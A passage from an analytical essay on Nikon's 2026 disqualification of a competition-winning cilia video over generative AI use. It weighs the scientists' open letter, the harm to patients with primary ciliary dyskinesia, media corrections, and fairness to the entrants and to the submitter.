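The indeterminate group is the hardest to handle, because declining such an entry may punish an honest person with poor records. That is a real drawback, but it seems acceptable for a top prize when the organiser has told entrants in advance what to keep. Nikon could keep such a film in the gallery with an accurate caption and give the ranked prize to the next entrant whose recording it had checked. It would have to drop the part of LCE Group's policy that lets the organiser remove a picture from the gallery without notifying the entrant,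 since an appeal is of little use to someone who doesn't know about the decision.

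## Harm, fairness and the questions Nikon left open

Nikon's ruling settled who won the prize but did little about the impression of PCD that the winning video had already spread around the world. The *Open letter to Nikon Small World in Motion* argues most fully that this impression did harm.

### The letter and its signatories

Mill and colleagues dated the letter 6 October and addressed it to Eric Flem, a communications manager at Nikon Instruments, and to the competition's organisers and judges. It was public by 8 October, when Mill called for signatures. Nikon ruled the next day, before the date the group had planned to send it. There is no evidence that the letter caused the decision, and it is unclear whether the group still sent it or how many people signed it.

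The signatories wrote on behalf of microscopists, PCD clinicians and researchers, and the charities that support patients. They had a strong claim to speak for patients. Catherine Kruljac, who founded PCD Australia, has the disease, and the heads of the PCD Foundation in the United States and PCD Support UK also signed. Heymut Omran coordinates PCD work in ERN-LUNG, a European network for rare lung diseases, and heads general paediatrics at Münster's university hospital.

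Their claim to speak for "the wider microscopy research community" was weaker, and they presumably wanted the signatures to support it. The sign-up form, *Sign the open letter to Nikon Small World in Motion*, was open to patients, relatives, clinicians, researchers and people in industry. Signatories could choose to be counted without being named.

The letter's argument about harm to patients runs roughly as follows:

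1. Nikon presented the video as a recording of a patient's cells.
2. Viewers therefore took it as evidence of what PCD looks like.
3. The video was wrong about how the cilia move, what airway cells look like and how clearly a microscope can film them.
4. Patients, families, charities, clinicians and scientists therefore have to correct a false impression every time someone shares it.

### Whether the video misled people about PCD

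Nikon presented the video as a recording of a child's cells, and the video showed the anatomy incorrectly. The complaints about movement and clarity are harder to check, but one serious error is enough to support the argument.

What viewers took from the video is much less certain. Reporters did believe it showed a real patient. Finlay and Reck wrote for CNN that it captured cell movement "in a child living with a rare genetic disorder". On 22 September, four days after microscopists had begun to object in public, Andres described it in Colossal as cilia from a child with PCD.

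News reports repeated this belief even after the objections. On 1 October, TechRadar opened its report on the accusations by describing airway cells moving "in a child's body". On 12 October, three days after the disqualification, TechSpot wrote that the video "captured tiny cilia beating in the airways of a child", and then listed reasons to doubt it.

This is good evidence that people mistook the video for a straightforward recording, but not that it gave them false beliefs about PCD. A casual viewer probably learned that cilia are tiny hairs, that they beat, and that in some children they beat badly, all of which is true. Few would have noticed or remembered the size of a nucleus. The signatories cited no survey of viewers and no clinician or student whom the video had misled, and their sign-up form called the portrayal only "potentially misleading".

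The fear is still reasonable. PCD affects roughly one person in 10,000 to 20,000, so most people will never knowingly meet a patient, and they have few other pictures to compare with a viral video. The signatories worried about researchers and clinicians who don't know the disease, and about the video staying near the top of search results for a long time. A lecturer looking for a clip of PCD could easily have chosen this one, because it was sharp, attractive and the winner of Nikon's first prize.

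A missed diagnosis would be a much more serious harm. Schultz, Peromaa and colleagues (2022), in *High-speed Video Microscopy Analysis for First-line Diagnosis of Primary Ciliary Dyskinesia*, warned that late diagnosis leads to bronchiectasis and serious lung damage. But the video seems unlikely to delay a diagnosis. A doctor typically suspects PCD because of symptoms, such as breathing trouble soon after birth or a wet cough that never clears, and refers the child to specialists who film the cilia themselves. The signatories did not claim that the video had caused a missed diagnosis.

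The publicity may have helped some families. The signatories acknowledged that the video had brought the disease more attention than such a rare condition could have attracted on its own, and that raising its profile mattered to them, "but not like this". A parent who recognised a child's symptoms in a news story would benefit whether or not the video showed the nuclei at the right size. Genuine footage would have been better, though it might not have won the prize or reached as many people.

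The harm to patients was therefore probably real but modest. Most of it is the work of correcting the record, which falls on small charities and busy clinicians who didn't cause the problem.

### Media corrections

Several news outlets published follow-up stories, but it is unclear whether CNN, PetaPixel or Colossal amended its September story about the award. Readers who find one of those stories through a search engine may never see a follow-up, so the original story needs a note about the disqualification.

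Syndication makes corrections harder. The Colorado broadcaster KRDO published its own copy of CNN's story, so a correction on CNN's site might not reach it. Colossal embedded the video from YouTube with a caption beneath it, so Nikon could rewrite its gallery caption without changing the one on Colossal.

Medical journals have a better system for correcting the record. Retraction Watch's *NEJM retracts case study for AI-manipulated imagery* (2026) described a picture the New England Journal of Medicine published on 18 April of black casts from the airways of an 87-year-old man with lung damage from a forest fire. The authors acknowledged altering it with AI, and the journal had retracted the item by 1 May, within 13 days of publication. Nikon took 23 days to withdraw its award. A retraction is also a formal notice about the original article, whereas each news outlet must decide for itself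 whether to revisit an old story.

### Trust in microscope images

The signatories also argued that if competitions reward synthesised pictures, people will come to accept such pictures as observations, first in competitions, then in teaching and science communication, and eventually in research.

The retracted picture supports their concern about research but not the order of events. An AI-altered image got into a leading medical journal five months before Nikon announced its award, so competitions were evidently not the way in. (The picture even included a tape measure, which is a useful reminder that a visible scale does not make an image trustworthy.)

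Specialists in other fields may also be less able to catch fakes. Chemistry World reported on a survey in which 250 scientists, including experts, found it essentially impossible to tell real microscope images from AI-generated ones. Quinn Besford of the Leibniz Institute of Polymer Research Dresden and Matthew Faria of the University of Melbourne ran the survey with their teams. Neither had been able to identify the fake nanomaterial images that Nadiia Davydiuk, a PhD researcher, made as a demonstration. Part of the reason may be that nanomaterials often have nothing like a nucleus whose length every specialist knows.

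The threat to trust is serious, but Nikon's award probably contributed little to it. The signatories have a stronger argument when they say that a leading microscope manufacturer should set a better example.

### The objection from beauty

One could object that the signatories judged a competition entry by the standards of a medical journal. Nikon's judges score visual impact as well as informational content, and microscopists add colours that the camera did not record.

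The signatories accepted all of this. They called false colour "normal and expected" and wrote that microscopists often work with artistic aims in mind. They objected only to generating content that nobody had recorded.

That reply is convincing on whether the video belonged in the competition, but the harm to patients came mainly from the caption. If Nikon had labelled the video as an illustration partly drawn by software, it would have misled few people about PCD, though it would still have been a strange winner.

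### The six requests

The letter ends with six requests. By early December 2026, Nikon had not fully met any of them, as far as is publicly known.

| Request | Status | Nikon's response |
|---|---|---|
| During the review, remove the "from a child" headline and add a note on the rendered elements and the review | Partly met | Had already changed the caption to mention a "rendition" and "post-processing"; any change to the headline is unknown |
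| Release the greyscale sequence with its frame rate, playback rate and duration | Unmet | No known release |
| Publish details of the sample, any drug, the labelling, the scale, the imaging and the reconstruction | Unmet | Nothing known beyond the technique, objective and scale bar already public |
| Publish the outcome with reasons; if the recording does not support the video, withdraw the award and reconsider first place | Partly met | Withdrew the award and changed the ranking, but gave no detailed reasons |
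| Set out permitted processing, required declarations and checks for future entries | Unmet | Promised to revisit the rules and procedures, without a date |
| Publish a statement on the case, on standards for AI imagery and on why accuracy matters to patients | Partly met | Published a statement on the case, but no standards |

The signatories wanted Nikon to reconsider first place among the remaining finalists. Nikon moved each finalist up one place, but it is unclear whether the judges compared the videos again.

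Nikon met the request that mattered most to the competition but neglected those most important to patients. Its statement of 9 October mentions neither patients nor PCD. A viewer who had learned about the disease from the video could read in the statement that the video broke a rule on generative AI, but not that the cells were the wrong shape.

There may be good reasons for withholding some of the material. Xu may want to publish the recording in a paper first, the patient's consent may not cover its release, and a detailed ruling might imply a judgement of Xu that Nikon wanted to avoid. But Nikon could still have added a sentence warning viewers not to treat the video as an example of PCD.

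### Fairness to the other entrants

Nguyen Nam Nhat received first place 23 days after the original announcement, when much of the press had already shown Xu's video as the winner. IT之家 and TechSpot both named Nguyen in their reports on the ruling, but *Nikon disqualifies scientific photography contest winner over generative AI use* did not mention him. Nikon can't give him the publicity he missed in September, though it can transfer the prize money fairly easily.

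Patrick Hickey, who moved from fifth place to fourth, was luckier because Quanta Magazine's *See Inside Cells Like Never Before in These Vivid Microscopic Images* (2026) put his video at the top of its gallery on 21 October. On a February morning in Edinburgh, with his garden dried up and the puddles frozen, Hickey cut about an inch from a turtle vine in his kitchen window and took it to his laboratory. There he filmed mitochondria, which generate a cell's energy, darting around the slower chloroplasts.

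Hickey depended on what he could find and see through the microscope. It is unfair to rank work like his below a video in which software could make the cells look however the user liked. This is the best reason for withdrawing the prize, and it applies even if Xu acted in good faith.

Mill and colleagues slightly overstated the case by describing all 347 entrants as people who had observed real specimens. That total presumably includes Xu, and Nikon has not announced a similar review of any other entry. The other entries may well be genuine, but the public has no more access to their original files than to Xu's.

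### Fairness to Xu

Xu has reason to complain about how the dispute unfolded, even though Nikon was right to disqualify the video. Nikon gave his entry first prize, defended his use of AI and then reversed its decision without a detailed explanation. He faced public accusations for about three weeks, and for at least the last week Nikon was reviewing documents that nobody else could see.

Some of the coverage was careless or unkind. Slashdot filed its item under a joke heading, "the CheatGPT dept", and combined it with unrelated accusations against staff at Dartmouth College. TechSpot described Xu as part of a "trend" of people entering AI-generated work in competitions meant for humans.

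The Taiwanese outlet 三立新聞網 reported on 3 October, in *Nikon攝影首獎爆造假爭議？* (2026), that Xu insisted he had not used AI. This conflicts with the other accounts, including one PetaPixel had published two days earlier. Anyone who read the Taiwanese report first might later conclude that Xu had lied, when the mistake was probably the reporter's.

The critics were still right to speak publicly before more people relied on the video. Nikon had given it a prize and a medical caption, and as specialists they could see that the anatomy was wrong. Their most useful comments were about details in the picture, such as the size of the nuclei or a cilium that appears from nowhere. Hirst's word "fabricated" is riskier because many readers will take it to mean deliberate deception, which nobody has established.

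Mill and colleagues were more careful, and their letter refers to Xu only as "the submitter". But Mill's call for signatures, published the day before Nikon ruled, went further than the letter in attributing the video to generative AI. Xu had denied generating the video, so this was in effect an accusation against him.

Some scientists said that Xu could have removed the doubts by sharing the greyscale video, according to TechSpot. That is a fair criticism, because he had named that footage as the reference for the cilia's motion. His not sharing it does not prove that the footage does not exist or that it shows something else. The patient's consent might not have covered sharing it, or Nikon might have asked him to wait, though neither is known to be the case.

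Nikon was sensible not to judge Xu's intent, because it could protect the other entrants without deciding whether he had been dishonest. Its silence about the recording is harder to defend, because it lets supporters and critics interpret the ruling as they like. If the review found genuine footage of beating cilia, Nikon could have cleared Xu of the most damaging allegation by saying so. The scientists who had risked their reputations to question the video deserved to know if it found none.

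### The response after the ruling

Melanie White and Christophe Leterrier both welcomed the decision when Khedkar asked them about it, but neither thought the matter should end there. White was glad that Nikon had taken the scientists' questions seriously and investigated, and Leterrier said it "did the right thing".

Leterrier called the ruling the start of a discussion about how AI is changing microscopy. He was encouraged by how much microscopists cared about authenticity, and said they now had work to do in communicating and educating people about it. White hoped that discussion of standards for AI in imaging and research would continue. She wanted researchers to be open about how much they use AI, and said the aim was to protect data integrity, reproducibility and public trust without restricting innovation.

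White's emphasis on standards seems to fit this case better. Xu designs microscopes for a living, so a lack of education about imaging probably wasn't the main problem. He and Nikon initially agreed that his use of AI was acceptable, and with a clear shared standard, both might have realized their mistake before the award. Education would help more with the journalists and viewers who had no way of knowing what an airway cell should look like.

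Mill's group wanted the discussion to cover research as well as competitions, including how scientists can efficiently document the provenance of their images. No microscopy society or journal is known to have adopted a new policy in response to the case.

The signatories also offered to help Nikon share genuine footage of healthy cilia and cilia affected by PCD. It is unclear whether Nikon has replied. Accepting would take little effort and would probably help patients more than further argument about Xu, because people looking up the disease could see how the cilia really move, including cases in which they hardly move.
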